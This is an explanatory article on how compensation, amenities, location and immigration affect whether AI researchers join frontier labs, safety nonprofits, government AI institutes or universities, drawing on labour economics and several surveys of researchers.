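# How pay, quality of life and location shape where AI researchers work

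## The jobs on offer and the reasons that could decide between them

AI researchers are the scientists and engineers who build, test and study artificial intelligence systems. Some work for frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others hold public-interest roles, which are AI jobs in nonprofits, government bodies or universities that serve a purpose other than the employer's profit. Many people could do either, so governments and charities that want to examine powerful AI systems recruit from much the same pool as the companies that build them, often at a disadvantage. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), says that government institutes in particular are at a disadvantage in recruiting because they cannot match the companies' pay.

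Pay may explain where many AI researchers work. But jobs also differ in hours, colleagues, purpose and city, and some researchers take the lower-paying offer.

### Four kinds of employer

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can serve as an example of the frontier labs. It is based in San Francisco, and in February 2026 it announced that London would become its largest research hub outside the US, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). It had only about 30 researchers in London at the time.

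METR is an independent AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, across the bay from San Francisco. It develops ways to measure what AI systems can do on their own and what risks follow. It recruits for on-site work, as in METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, and offers unlimited leave, catered lunch and dinner, and help with relocation, as a technology company might. METR's *Careers* also promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", though base salary excludes company shares, which a nonprofit cannot offer.

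Governments have set up institutes of their own. The American one is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It evaluates the companies' models, with their voluntary cooperation. Its parent agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Careers at CAISSI* gives the institute's offices as Washington and downtown San Francisco. Some other AI jobs at NIST are at the agency's campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland. CAISSI is not based there, although its vacancy notices carry that address. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). AISI is in central London. The European Union's AI Office, in Brussels, has a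 different job, enforcing the AI Act.

The last group is universities. 80,000 Hours lists academic research groups at the University of California, Berkeley among the alternatives to a lab. METR is also in Berkeley.

### Which employer, and which work

Discussions of this subject tend to conflate the choice of whom to work for with the choice of what to work on. Frontier labs employ people both for capabilities work, which is research or engineering meant to make AI systems more able, and for safety work, which is meant to make them less dangerous. Anthropic had more than 200 staff in London in April 2026, of whom around 60 were AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026). Those 60 chose a frontier lab without choosing capabilities work, whereas a university scientist who publishes a cheaper way to train large models has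 chosen capabilities work outside a frontier lab.

Researchers have different reasons for choosing where to work and for choosing whether to work on safety. Their employer determines their access to unreleased models, large amounts of computing power and strong collaborators, and 80,000 Hours argues that these can make safety research better at a lab than outside one. A researcher might therefore join a lab because she worries about AI, so no one could tell from a record of her move from a nonprofit to Anthropic whether she had given up safety work.

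The two kinds of work can be hard to separate. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model toward the answers people prefer when they compare its outputs. 80,000 Hours says it is widely considered safety research but has arguably sped up the whole field, since a model that follows instructions is a more useful product. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that most safety work at the labs "enables or excuses continued scaling" (building ever larger models) without solving the hard problems. If that is right, nobody can work for a lab without contributing to the harm. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of this research still reduces risk on balance, but concedes that people in the field disagree sharply about which research does.

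In explaining a researcher's career choice, though, what she believes matters more than who is right. If the essay persuades her, she faces one decision instead of the two she would face if she agreed with 80,000 Hours, and she doesn't see a safety post at a lab as a compromise.

Employers can also change the second decision after a researcher has made it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead. METR has begun placing researchers inside frontier labs to investigate incidents and test the labs' monitoring, so a person can now work inside a lab while being paid by a nonprofit.

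### Weighing pay against everything else

Economists use the word amenity for anything other than pay that a worker cares about in a job or place. Short hours, good colleagues, a free choice of research topic and a home near one's parents are all amenities. An amenity can also be bad, as when a researcher works for a company she thinks is reckless.

Lamadon, Lise and colleagues (2025), in *Labor Market Matching, Wages, and Amenities*, a study of Swedish workers, treat the value of a job as the usefulness of its wage minus the burden of doing it, net of amenities. Put two such jobs side by side, allow for money the worker has from elsewhere, and a simple rule comes out. A researcher takes job B over the better-paid job A when

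a(B) − a(A) > u(m + w(A)) − u(m + w(B))

The terms w(A) and w(B) are the total yearly compensation in each job, made up of salary, bonus and the value of company shares. The term m is the researcher's yearly income from other sources, such as investments or shares she already owns. The terms a(A) and a(B) are what the amenities of each job are worth to her in particular. The utility function u converts money into the same units as the amenities. The left side is what she gains in amenities by taking B, and the right side is what the lost pay would have been worth to her.

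Utility rises with money, but more and more slowly. The first $50,000 a year pays for rent and food, while another $50,000 on top of a million changes very little. A common way to model this is to let u be the logarithm, which implies that people will give up the same percentage of their total income for a given amenity however rich they are. Suppose that percentage is 10 and job A pays $400,000. A researcher with no other income would give up $40,000 a year for job B's amenities. A colleague with identical tastes and another $1 million a year from old shares would give up $140,000, because each dollar matters less to her.

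Some lab employees who have grown rich surely find it easy to leave. But 80,000 Hours also describes "golden handcuffs", compensation that companies arrange to reward people for staying, at least for the first few years. Shares that an employee already owns raise m and make a pay cut easier to bear, while shares that she will get only if she stays are part of w(A) and make the cut larger. Wealth also does little to make the higher offer less attractive to a researcher who means to give most of her pay away. Her hundredth donated dollar does roughly as much good as her first, so for her the curve of u hardly flattens.

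The $40,000 and the $140,000 are compensating differentials, meaning the pay a worker gives up for a better amenity or the extra pay she needs to accept a worse one. The idea goes back at least to Adam Smith in 1776, and it implies that employers with unpleasant jobs should have to pay more. How much more depends on how strongly the last person they need to hire dislikes the job, not on how the average person feels about it. If half of all researchers object to a lab, it need not pay extra for that as long as the other half can fill its posts.

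Evidence for the theory is mixed. *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality* quotes Brown's 1980 survey of the literature, which found "some clear support for the theory but an uncomfortable number of exceptions." Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, attributes much of this inconsistency to biased estimates. Skilled people tend to get both good pay and good conditions, so if the data do not record skill, good conditions do not appear to lower pay. Estimates can also be biased because workers take time to find better jobs and choose when to move.

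Frontier AI labs pay more and also offer more computing power, newer models and prized colleagues, which fits poorly with the theory that better amenities offset lower pay. Sorkin (2017), in *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference*, calls such amenities augmenting because they add to the advantage of high pay, while compensating amenities offset it. A public-interest employer has to make up for both lower pay and fewer of these amenities with something else, such as independence, purpose, time or location.

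### Why place is hard to isolate

A researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area or London can leave a lab for a safety job without moving house or changing her children's school. In the Bay Area, OpenAI, METR, UC Berkeley and one of CAISSI's two offices are all within commuting distance of one another. The London offices are even closer together. Google DeepMind is in King's Cross, and Eastern Eye reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had signed a lease in the same neighbourhood and that Anthropic was taking space for 800 people in the adjoining Knowledge Quarter. AISI's office is also in central London.

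In the formula, each job's amenities are the value of its place plus the value of everything else. When both jobs are in the same city, the place values are equal and cancel, so someone's feelings about San Francisco cannot explain why she chose OpenAI over METR.

Location can matter for a post in Washington, Gaithersburg or Brussels, but other conditions attached to the post can matter too. In *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the European Commission says it expects to fill about 40 posts in the office during 2027, all in Brussels. Applicants need EU citizenship and a working command of two EU languages, and the first contract lasts one year, with extensions up to six. If an engineer in San Francisco passes this up, nobody can tell from the refusal alone whether the reason was Brussels, the contract, the pay or her citizenship.

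A cleaner comparison would hold the job fixed and vary only the city. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* came close to this when it advertised a research scientist post at the American institute with a duty station in either Washington or San Francisco. The city that successful applicants chose would be better evidence about place than any comparison between employers, although one vacancy is a very small sample.

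For people who live elsewhere, taking one of these jobs can mean leaving their country. Lamadon and colleagues include in their model a one-off shock that a worker experiences only if she changes jobs, and leaving one's country is a large one. But someone in Warsaw or Nairobi who must move to the Bay Area for a lab must also move there for METR, so the move may decide whether she comes at all without favouring either employer. It starts to affect her choice between employers when one of them will let her work where she already lives. AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* lists desks in government offices in six cities besides London, including Edinburgh, Cardiff and Bristol, and a researcher settled in one of those cities can join without moving.

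### What people say, what they choose, and who they are

Two kinds of evidence can be used to estimate how much people value the amenities. One is stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose or value. Their great advantage is that an interviewer can ask about a job that does not exist, or ask about Brussels and the one-year contract separately. But people don't have to act on their answers, and most would rather tell a stranger that they care about the mission than admit they care about the money.

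Revealed preferences are what people's choices imply they value. Sorkin explains the logic with two firms of equal size that make the same number of offers, at random, to each other's workers. If more workers accept firm A's offers than firm B's, workers on the whole prefer A. If B nevertheless pays more, A must have better amenities. Sorkin applied a version of this logic to American employment records covering about half a million firms and found that over a third of direct moves between employers came with a cut in earnings. He credits better amenities with only 40 percent of the moves to lower-paying firms and attributes the rest to layoffs and private misfortune. His records also don't include hours, so some jobs that seem to have better amenities may just have a shorter week. And because choices reveal only the value of a job's pay and amenities together, they can't show which amenity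 attracted workers.

Sorkin's method assumes that workers broadly agree on which firms are better. Lamadon and colleagues drop that assumption and find that Swedish workers agree on which firms pay the most but disagree on which they would rather work for. Compensating differentials, the pay differences that offset a job's other qualities, account for more than 65 percent of the variation in wages across employers for the lowest type of worker, but only 12 percent for the highest type. If AI researchers resemble the highest type, most of the pay gaps they face reflect better and worse jobs rather than compensation for other qualities. That is far from certain, because a national sample of workers is a weak guide to employers that some applicants believe to be dangerous.

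A more basic obstacle, described in *Job Amenities and Earnings Inequality*, is that researchers cannot identify workers who had similar offers and chose differently. At the end of September 2026, for example, NIST listed all six CAISSI teams as not hiring, and in November AISI had no technical roles open. Someone who joined OpenAI that autumn may have had no offer from either institute to turn down, so we cannot infer from her choice how she would have ranked them.

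Selection can also mislead, since a difference between groups may come from who joins them rather than from what the job does to them. 80,000 Hours warns job-seekers that lab employees "are selected for their belief in the company's decisions", so their enthusiasm is a poor guide for a newcomer. It also warns that colleagues can change a person's mind about the risks. If a survey found lab staff more relaxed about AI than METR staff, either mechanism could explain the result.

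Money can mislead in the same way. A researcher who spent four years at a lab and sold her shares before taking an enormous pay cut at a nonprofit looks unusually devoted to anyone who doesn't know about the shares. In the formula, they would mistake a large m for a large a(B). To tell the two apart, someone would need to know her wealth on the day she chose. Separating belief from influence would also mean questioning the same people before they joined and again some time after.

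## What AI researchers say they want from a job

The fullest survey of what AI researchers want from a job is now almost seven years old. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, ran it to learn how the United States could attract and keep people with AI skills. *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports the results. CSET identified nearly 3,500 people who had written an AI-related dissertation between 2014 and 2018 at one of the 20 top-ranked American universities for AI. It found email addresses for 2,325 of them and sent out the questionnaire between November 2019 and January 2020. It received 254 complete replies, a response rate of 11 percent.

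The 254 respondents resemble the wider group in where they took their first degree, where they work now and when they finished, but they include too many academics. Some 54 percent worked in universities and 38 percent in the private sector, compared with 34 percent and 60 percent in CSET's study of CVs from the same generation. University staff publish their email addresses and may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire.

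The sample's tilt toward academics matters because academics and company staff answer differently. About half the sample also ranked what a country needs to build up AI talent, and CSET's *Views of AI PhD Recipients on Resources to Build the Domestic Talent* gives the results by employer. A strong private sector was a top-three need for 71 percent of private-sector staff but only 46 percent of academics. Academics generally accept lower pay to stay in universities, so the survey probably understates how much AI PhDs as a whole care about money.

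### Three tiers of motives

CSET asked respondents how important each of nine factors is in making a job attractive, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 3 (extremely). Aiken and colleagues sort the average ratings into roughly three tiers:

- growth opportunities, colleagues and professional culture, the ability to pursue one's research interests, and interesting technical challenges
- location and salary, close behind
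- social impact, family considerations, and access to computing power and data

Between 64 and 70 percent of respondents called each of the top four factors extremely important. The differences between tiers are small, though, and a majority rated every factor at least somewhat important. About half called social impact extremely important, about the same share as for location and salary. Its average rating is lower, so more people must have said it doesn't matter to them at all. A safety nonprofit with 20 vacancies can ignore them and recruit from the half who called social impact extremely important.

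The top four factors also don't obviously favour one kind of employer. *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) found that researchers in both industry and academia gave freedom and choice as their main reasons for working where they did. Those in industry often meant freedom from having to raise money, while those in universities meant freedom to work on what they believed in, even though they had to raise money to do it. A researcher who tells CSET that she wants to pursue her research interests could therefore have chosen either OpenAI or METR for that reason.

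### Location and social impact in imagined and actual jobs

CSET also asked respondents how they had chosen where to work after the PhD. Here 63 percent named location among their most important considerations, which raised it to the top tier of factors. Social impact fell in importance, with only 42 percent of US citizens and an even smaller share of international graduates naming it. Aiken and colleagues conclude that location may add little to a job's appeal in the abstract but weigh heavily when people actually choose.

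These results don't establish that researchers say they want impact but then choose jobs by location, because the two questions took different forms. For the imagined job, respondents rated each of nine factors separately and could call all of them extremely important. For the past decision, they picked up to five considerations from a list of the same nine plus immigration concerns. A respondent who thinks the four top-tier factors are extremely important and location somewhat important might pick those four and use her last pick on location. Location would then look more important in her real choice than in her imagined one, although her preferences had not changed. If everyone had picked five of the ten at random, each would have scored about 50 percent, so 63 percent is only 13 points above chance.

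The new format explains less well why location and social impact diverged. About half of respondents called each extremely important, so a new format that treated the two alike should have moved them in the same direction.

One plausible reason is that people picturing an attractive job think about the work and assume they would be happy living wherever it is. Someone with an offer in Pittsburgh and a partner working in Seattle can't assume that. People may also rule out jobs in places that don't suit them before they apply, then choose among the rest by colleagues and topic. That would hurt an employer in Gaithersburg or Brussels a good deal.

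Another possibility is that respondents had settled down since their first job and had come to take their location for granted. *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) reports that, in the same survey, 54 percent of those working in the United States called location extremely important in a future job, compared with 33 percent of those working abroad. Most of the US group had no plans to leave, while those abroad were much more likely to expect another move. If settling down made people indifferent to location, the US group should have been less likely to call it extremely important.

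The gap seems to depend more on citizenship than on residence. The figure was 64 percent among US citizens working in the United States, which implies about 36 percent among non-citizens working there, close to the figure for people abroad. Much of the strong feeling about location in this survey therefore comes from Americans choosing among places in their own country.

Respondents may also misremember why they chose a job. If so, they would probably overstate social impact, since most people would like to remember choosing a job for the good of the world. The small number who named it is therefore fairly credible as a description of how they chose, but weaker evidence of what they valued. Hardly any of them would have been considering an offer from a nonprofit or a government agency, and concern for impact can't decide between two employers that seem equally useful to society. Some may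 also have come to care more about impact since then. CSET surveyed them only once, so nobody can tell whether their answers differed because their views had changed or because the questions were different.

### How nonprofit and government jobs rated

Respondents said how likely they were to consider a job in each sector. CSET then randomly assigned each respondent two sectors and asked how attractive a typical job in those sectors would be on each factor, so about 100 people rated each sector.

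| Employer | Would consider a job there | Most attractive for | Least attractive for |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 75% | Colleagues, technical challenges, research interests | Salary and benefits |
| Large company | 68% | Salary and benefits, computing power and data | – |
| Small company | 44% | Growth opportunities | – |
| Nonprofit | 34% | Social impact, then colleagues | Salary and benefits (lowest of the five) |
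| Government | 31% | Social impact | Growth, colleagues, research interests (lowest of the five on each) |

Respondents rated government worst on three of the four things they cared about most. They also disliked its pay, though a little less than nonprofit pay, and a raise would not change what they thought of the colleagues or the freedom to choose a topic. They rated government above nonprofits and small companies on computing power and data. Nonprofits had a narrower problem, since respondents liked the people and the purpose but disliked the pay. METR tries to address this by promising base salaries that match the labs'.

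These ratings reflect how AI PhDs pictured the typical nonprofit or agency in 2019, before METR and the UK's AI Security Institute existed. A few respondents may have been thinking of OpenAI, which had been purely a nonprofit until earlier that year.

They were also mostly rating jobs that nobody had offered them. Most respondents had heard from a recruiter about a company or university job, but fewer than one in five had heard from one about a government or nonprofit job. Zwetsloot put the government share at 19 percent in an interview with Federal News Network, and suggested that some respondents may have been thinking seriously about government work for the first time as they answered. He also thought they were wrong about the quality of colleagues at many agencies.

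Aiken and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether more recruiting would change anyone's mind. Government agencies and nonprofits may recruit less because they have fewer jobs to fill, or because they expect to be turned down. Respondents were also most likely to consider the sector they already worked in, and the sample had too many academics, so the 75 percent figure for universities is probably too high.

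Zwetsloot did not think 31 percent was bad news, since it would probably be enough to fill a lot of the government's needs for AI PhDs. The US government's institute for evaluating AI models, for example, could fill every post from a tiny fraction of the people willing to consider one. But people can say they would consider a job without committing to anything, and the share who would accept one at a government salary must be smaller.

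### US citizens and international graduates

Among international graduates working in the United States, 61 percent named salary and benefits as a factor in their actual choice after the PhD, compared with 41 percent of US citizens. Family and friends were a factor for 12 percent of the international graduates and 43 percent of the citizens. The international graduates also named social impact less often. Immigration was a concern for 44 percent of them and for none of the citizens.

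This difference doesn't show that people from abroad care more about money. When CSET asked about an attractive future job, the two groups did not differ significantly on salary. The difference appears only in the decision they had already made, and graduates on temporary visas made that decision under pressures that citizens did not face. Those whose families lived on another continent also had less reason to use one of their five picks on family.

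Selection explains part of the difference over family. A graduate who badly wanted to live near her parents in Seoul has probably moved back, so she is not among the 69 international graduates who were still in the country. Family was the most common reason people gave for leaving.

The differences are mildly encouraging for American government employers. US citizens have the easiest route into federal jobs, and they also care more about social impact. Aiken told Federal News Network that about 37 percent of them would consider a government job.

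### Surveys of AI and computing staff since 2024

The most widely reported recent survey comes from G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that also competes for AI staff. *What AI Experts Want From Their Employers* covers 750 AI professionals in the United States, surveyed in November and December 2024. The commercial studio of the news company Semafor produced the report as a paid partnership, and Semafor's journalists were not involved.

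Respondents chose the three things that would most make them seriously consider a job offer. The most common choices were base salary and bonuses (38 percent), the chance to work on cutting-edge AI (33 percent) and better benefits (32 percent). Location (14 percent) and a match between personal values and the company's purpose (13 percent) came last. G42 nevertheless concludes that pay matters less than cutting-edge projects, freedom to experiment and the sense of shaping something bigger, but the survey figures are more trustworthy than this conclusion.

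Few of the 750 respondents can be anything like frontier researchers. According to IT Brew's *What top AI talent wants*, 69.5 percent had less than three years' experience. Among those who described their work as research, 70 percent were interested in moving into IT infrastructure and support, and about half would have considered changing jobs for a base salary between $100,000 and $200,000.

In the G42 sample, 44 percent of research-focused staff would immediately consider an offer with higher pay, compared with 62 percent of those who put AI systems into use. Making their own decisions was very important to 51 percent of the researchers and 39 percent of the other group. This fits CSET's description of researchers as caring about pay but caring more about the work, although the G42 researchers also wanted job security more than their colleagues did.

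G42's figures also help with the puzzle about social impact. Half of the junior staff called a match between their values and the company's purpose very important, but only 13 percent of the whole sample put it in their top three. Salary and benefits fell much less, from 68 percent to 38 percent. The comparison is loose, because the ratings were about what people find important in a job and the top-three question was about a possible offer. But neither question asked about a choice people had already made, so having to choose among factors may by itself push values down the list more than pay. The format of the question may therefore explain more of CSET's drop in social impact than it first seemed to.

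The best recent survey without a commercial interest is *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), which questioned 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. Respondents ranked a list of considerations, with 1 as the most important. Pay had the best average rank, at 2.31. Professional development (3.26), work-life balance (3.38) and location (3.47) came next, with similar averages, followed by workplace culture (4.09). Ethical concerns came last among the named factors, at 5.01.

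The study's strength is that it also recorded where people had applied. Almost two-thirds had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. When a student voiced a concern, say about military uses of her work, and had applied to a company with military contracts, the questionnaire showed her the conflict and asked what she thought of it. Only 55 percent of these students said they were now less likely to apply. Of those who said it would make no difference, about a fifth said the prestige and salary outweighed their concern, and about as many said such companies were impossible to avoid.

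Abdalla and colleagues note that people who answer surveys without being paid tend to be more socially engaged than average, so ethics may rank even lower among computer science students in general. But these students are a weak guide to AI researchers. Many of the Canadians wrote that they were desperate for any job at all, and someone choosing between a salary and no salary will almost inevitably put pay first. A researcher with offers from Anthropic and METR doesn't face that choice. The survey also covered military work, exploitative working conditions, the environment, privacy and mental health, but not whether AI itself might be dangerous.

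Scientists in general put pay lower. Research POP's *What makes scientists happy at work?* (2026) summarises a survey by the journal *Nature* of 3,882 scientists who chose to take part in May and June 2026. Meaningful work, flexibility and job security all mattered more to their satisfaction than salary. In Scientific American's *Scientists on the Move*, ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, reports on its older survey of 10,000 researchers. For academic jobs, the chance to work on a topic of particular interest came first, while 21 percent mentioned salary and 18 percent location. Most scientists, though, never get an offer at several times a professor's pay, and it is easy to rank salary low when the salaries on offer are all similar.

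### Computing power

Computing power came in the bottom tier in 2019, which is surprising if it is one of the main attractions of a frontier lab. CSET later surveyed AI researchers in the United States directly about computing power, in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024). It collected 410 complete replies, mostly in June 2022, and 67 percent of them came from academics. Ninety percent of respondents rated talent as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of computing power. If their budget doubled, about half said they would first hire people and about a fifth said they would first buy more computing power. Most of the academics did not name computing power as a major factor that could make them leave for industry.

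Taken at face value, this suggests that government spending on chips for academics would not keep many of them from joining companies. But the researchers who already used the most computing power worried most about not having enough, and they most resemble frontier lab staff. The survey also closed a few months before ChatGPT came out, and studying the largest models today requires either a great deal of computing power or access to a company that has it.

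Technical people may now value access more highly. Hale (2026), in *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI*, reports on software developers who would rather have unlimited use of AI tools than a 10 percent raise. Developers are not AI researchers, and using AI tools is not the same as training models, but these developers were choosing between an amenity and a specific amount of pay, a choice the CSET and G42 questionnaires never offer.

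### A lab offer against a safety offer

None of these surveys includes a choice between a job at a frontier lab and one at a safety organisation. The closest are those collected in *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They include the question "Why not work on AI safety?" for people in industry and academia, but that question is about the kind of work, not the employer, salary or city.

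The general surveys also don't show how many researchers would find a safety mission attractive. "Social impact" could mean better cancer screening or a cheaper search engine, and someone who thinks powerful AI will cure diseases could seek impact through capabilities work at a lab. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question about what worries them most about AI. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the answers suggest that a threat to humanity's existence is not the biggest worry for most of them. The question may undercount concern, because a researcher who puts misinformation first may also fear extinction. Still, safety organisations seem to recruit by appealing to a worry that most researchers don't put first.

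Pay is the other large gap. CSET's respondents answered almost three years before ChatGPT, when universities and big technology companies were the main competitors for researchers. Even G42's fieldwork ended in December 2024. When half of CSET's sample called salary extremely important, they were thinking of the salaries they knew, and nobody knows how they would have answered if they had a present-day lab offer. Someone who sincerely ranks colleagues above pay when the difference is $50,000 may reverse the order when it is $1 million.

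*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) already uses a better kind of question. Researchers consider an offer of $1 million in unrestricted research funding from their own institution in return for a lower salary over the next five years, with nothing else about the job changing. They then state the smallest salary they would accept. Someone earning $160,000 who answers $150,000 is willing to give up $10,000 a year, or $50,000 in all, for the funding, and that amount is a compensating differential for one amenity.

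With the same design, a researcher at Anthropic could read about a job at METR on the same topic, with similar hours and an office in the same city, and enter the lowest total compensation she would accept. A second version could change only the location, to Washington, and the difference between her two answers would be the extra pay she would want for moving there.

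## Countries, cities and visas

CSET surveyed only people with US PhDs. A few weeks earlier, in September and October 2019, Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues asked AI researchers around the world which countries they might move to, and why (*Skilled and Mobile*, 2021). They contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the most prestigious machine learning conferences, and 524 (17 percent) completed the survey. Respondents worked or studied in 27 countries, with 209 in the United States, 54 in the United Kingdom and no more than 25 in any other country.

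### Where researchers said they would go

Respondents marked which of ten countries they had a better than 25 percent chance of moving to within three years. Among people not already living in the country, 58 percent marked the United States, 35 percent the United Kingdom, 28 percent Canada, 25 percent Switzerland, 16 percent France and 10 percent China, according to *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a second report on the same survey. About half of those with a first degree from China marked China, compared with around 5 percent of everyone else.

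Only 22 percent of the sample lived outside the United States and did not think they might move there. Some of them had no plans to move anywhere, so the share opposed to moving to the United States in particular was smaller.

One chance in four is a low threshold, though. US residents were the most settled group in the survey, yet only 37 percent of them said they were unlikely to leave. The other 63 percent can't all have been about to leave, so the answers are better read as a ranking of countries than as a forecast of migration.

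The survey also asked what mattered in deciding whether to move abroad, and respondents could choose as many factors as they liked:

| Factor | Share calling it important |
|---|---|
| Good professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate | 66% |
| Personal relations in the destination country | 60% |
| Ease of immigration, or incentives to come | 47% |
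| Immigration difficulties in the current country | 24% |

The list did not include salary. Someone who would move for higher pay and someone who would move to work with a particular professor would both have marked professional opportunities, so the 91 percent figure doesn't show whether pay or colleagues mattered more. The figures for politics and personal ties are more informative because they show that a majority cared about things an employer can't change except by opening an office somewhere else. Among people living in Asia, 41 percent marked the political climate and 36 percent marked personal relations, compared with roughly 65 percent for each in Europe and North America.

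### Complaints about visas

When the survey asked about serious problems for AI research in the respondent's own country, 69 percent of US residents included the visa and immigration problems of foreign researchers and students. So did 44 percent of residents in the United Kingdom, 29 percent in Canada, and between 10 and 18 percent in Switzerland, China, Germany and France.

Zwetsloot and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for the United States is legal, while China's obstacles are professional, cultural and political. They also point out that a country with little demand for foreign researchers would get few complaints about visas even if its system were bad. The small groups are another reason for caution. Only 21 respondents lived in China, so 16 percent of them is about three people.

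In CSET's immigration brief, 60 percent of the 69 non-citizens working in the United States had personally run into significant difficulties with the immigration system, compared with 12 percent (about three of 24) of those working in other countries. Over three-quarters of those with difficulties in the United States said the experience made them more likely to leave. Yet 74 percent of the temporary residents planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship.

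Those respondents had stayed in the United States, but CSET also surveyed 43 graduates who had left. Nearly 60 percent of them called family extremely relevant to their decision, and about the same share said this of job opportunities abroad. Fourteen people (33 percent) said it of the US immigration system. When the graduates explained the decision in their own words, 23 percent brought up immigration, mentioning expired visas or a spouse who was not allowed to work. Aiken and colleagues infer that easier visas would keep some graduates, while others would go home whatever the law was.

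Neither survey can include people whom the visa system kept from coming, and respondents had the political climate of 2019 in mind.

### Where researchers went

People already settled in the United States have mostly stayed, in line with stated intentions. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 researchers who had taken their first degree in China and were at American institutions when they published at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had joined Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere. In that time they lived through a pandemic, long delays in renewing visas and a series of espionage indictments, many of which collapsed. In a 2021 survey cited in the paper, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government.

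Of the 87 researchers, 41 work for companies and 40 are professors, and many of those in companies came from universities. Their careers suggest, as a rough guide, that when settled researchers move, they change employer, and often sector, but stay in the country.

A sample from China gives the opposite impression. The Hoover Institution examined the 356 researchers credited on seven papers by DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, and found that most of those who had trained in the United States had gone back to China. But the sample includes only people who ended up working with DeepSeek, so it leaves out nearly everyone who trained in the United States and then took a job at Google. Hoover's more useful finding is that over half of the 356 had never held a position outside China.

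That agrees with the broadest data on where AI researchers work. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at NeurIPS 2025 and treats the country where a person earned their first degree as their country of origin. It continues a series that ran up to 2022 in MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. The table combines its figures for 2022 and 2025 with the 2019 figures that Sheehan and Zhuang give.

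| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At US institutions | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| At Chinese institutions | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those now in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

Multiplying the last two rows shows that people who took their first degree in China and stayed there made up 26 percent of all authors in 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. About half of this increase reflects the growing number of Chinese graduates rather than any change in researchers' preferences. That growth alone would have raised the figure to about 32 percent if graduates had kept staying at the 2022 rate. The remaining seven points come from a larger share staying. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a separate analysis in *The Economist*, which puts the Chinese share of researchers lower, at half, but also finds that nearly 70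 percent of them stayed.

The Carnegie Endowment offers two likely reasons why more of them stay: jobs in China's AI industry are easier to find, and American visas for Chinese graduate students in science and engineering are harder to get. Damien Ma, one of the study's two authors, describes this as both a push and a pull in The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Both changes happened at the same time, so a count of conference authors can't separate their effects.

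The count also measures universities better than frontier labs, because it omits researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic whose work stays secret. Google was the top institution in 2022 and Peking University in 2025, which may partly reflect American companies publishing less. The decline of the US share in the table is therefore poor evidence that frontier labs are becoming less able to attract and keep researchers.

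The United States still takes in far more researchers than it loses. In the Carnegie Endowment's sample, 2,145 more people work in the United States than took their first degree there, while 1,729 fewer work in China than took theirs there. For every American-educated researcher in China there are 30 Chinese-educated ones in the United States, down from 46 in 2022. China has made itself easier to enter, but this has not closed the gap. *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that China introduced a visa for scientists and offered lucrative grants over the past two years. The lack of effect fits the 2019 survey, in which hardly anyone from outside China wanted to go there and few residents of China complained about visas.

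Europe keeps 60 percent of the researchers it educates, compared with 89 percent for the United States and 77 percent for South Korea. It has become slightly more attractive to work in since 2022, although ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the ranking of top institutions. The 40 percent who left are an obvious group for AISI or the EU's AI Office to recruit. Many still have family in Europe, and the European citizens among them would meet the AI Office's citizenship rule. But many of them probably left for better-paid jobs.

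### New arrivals and the H-1B fee

All these figures compare where people studied with where they work now, so they reflect decades of moves and change slowly when a country becomes less welcoming. The number of recent arrivals changes faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. Together, these percentages imply that arrivals had already fallen by a little under half before the last year. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, by Stanford's count.

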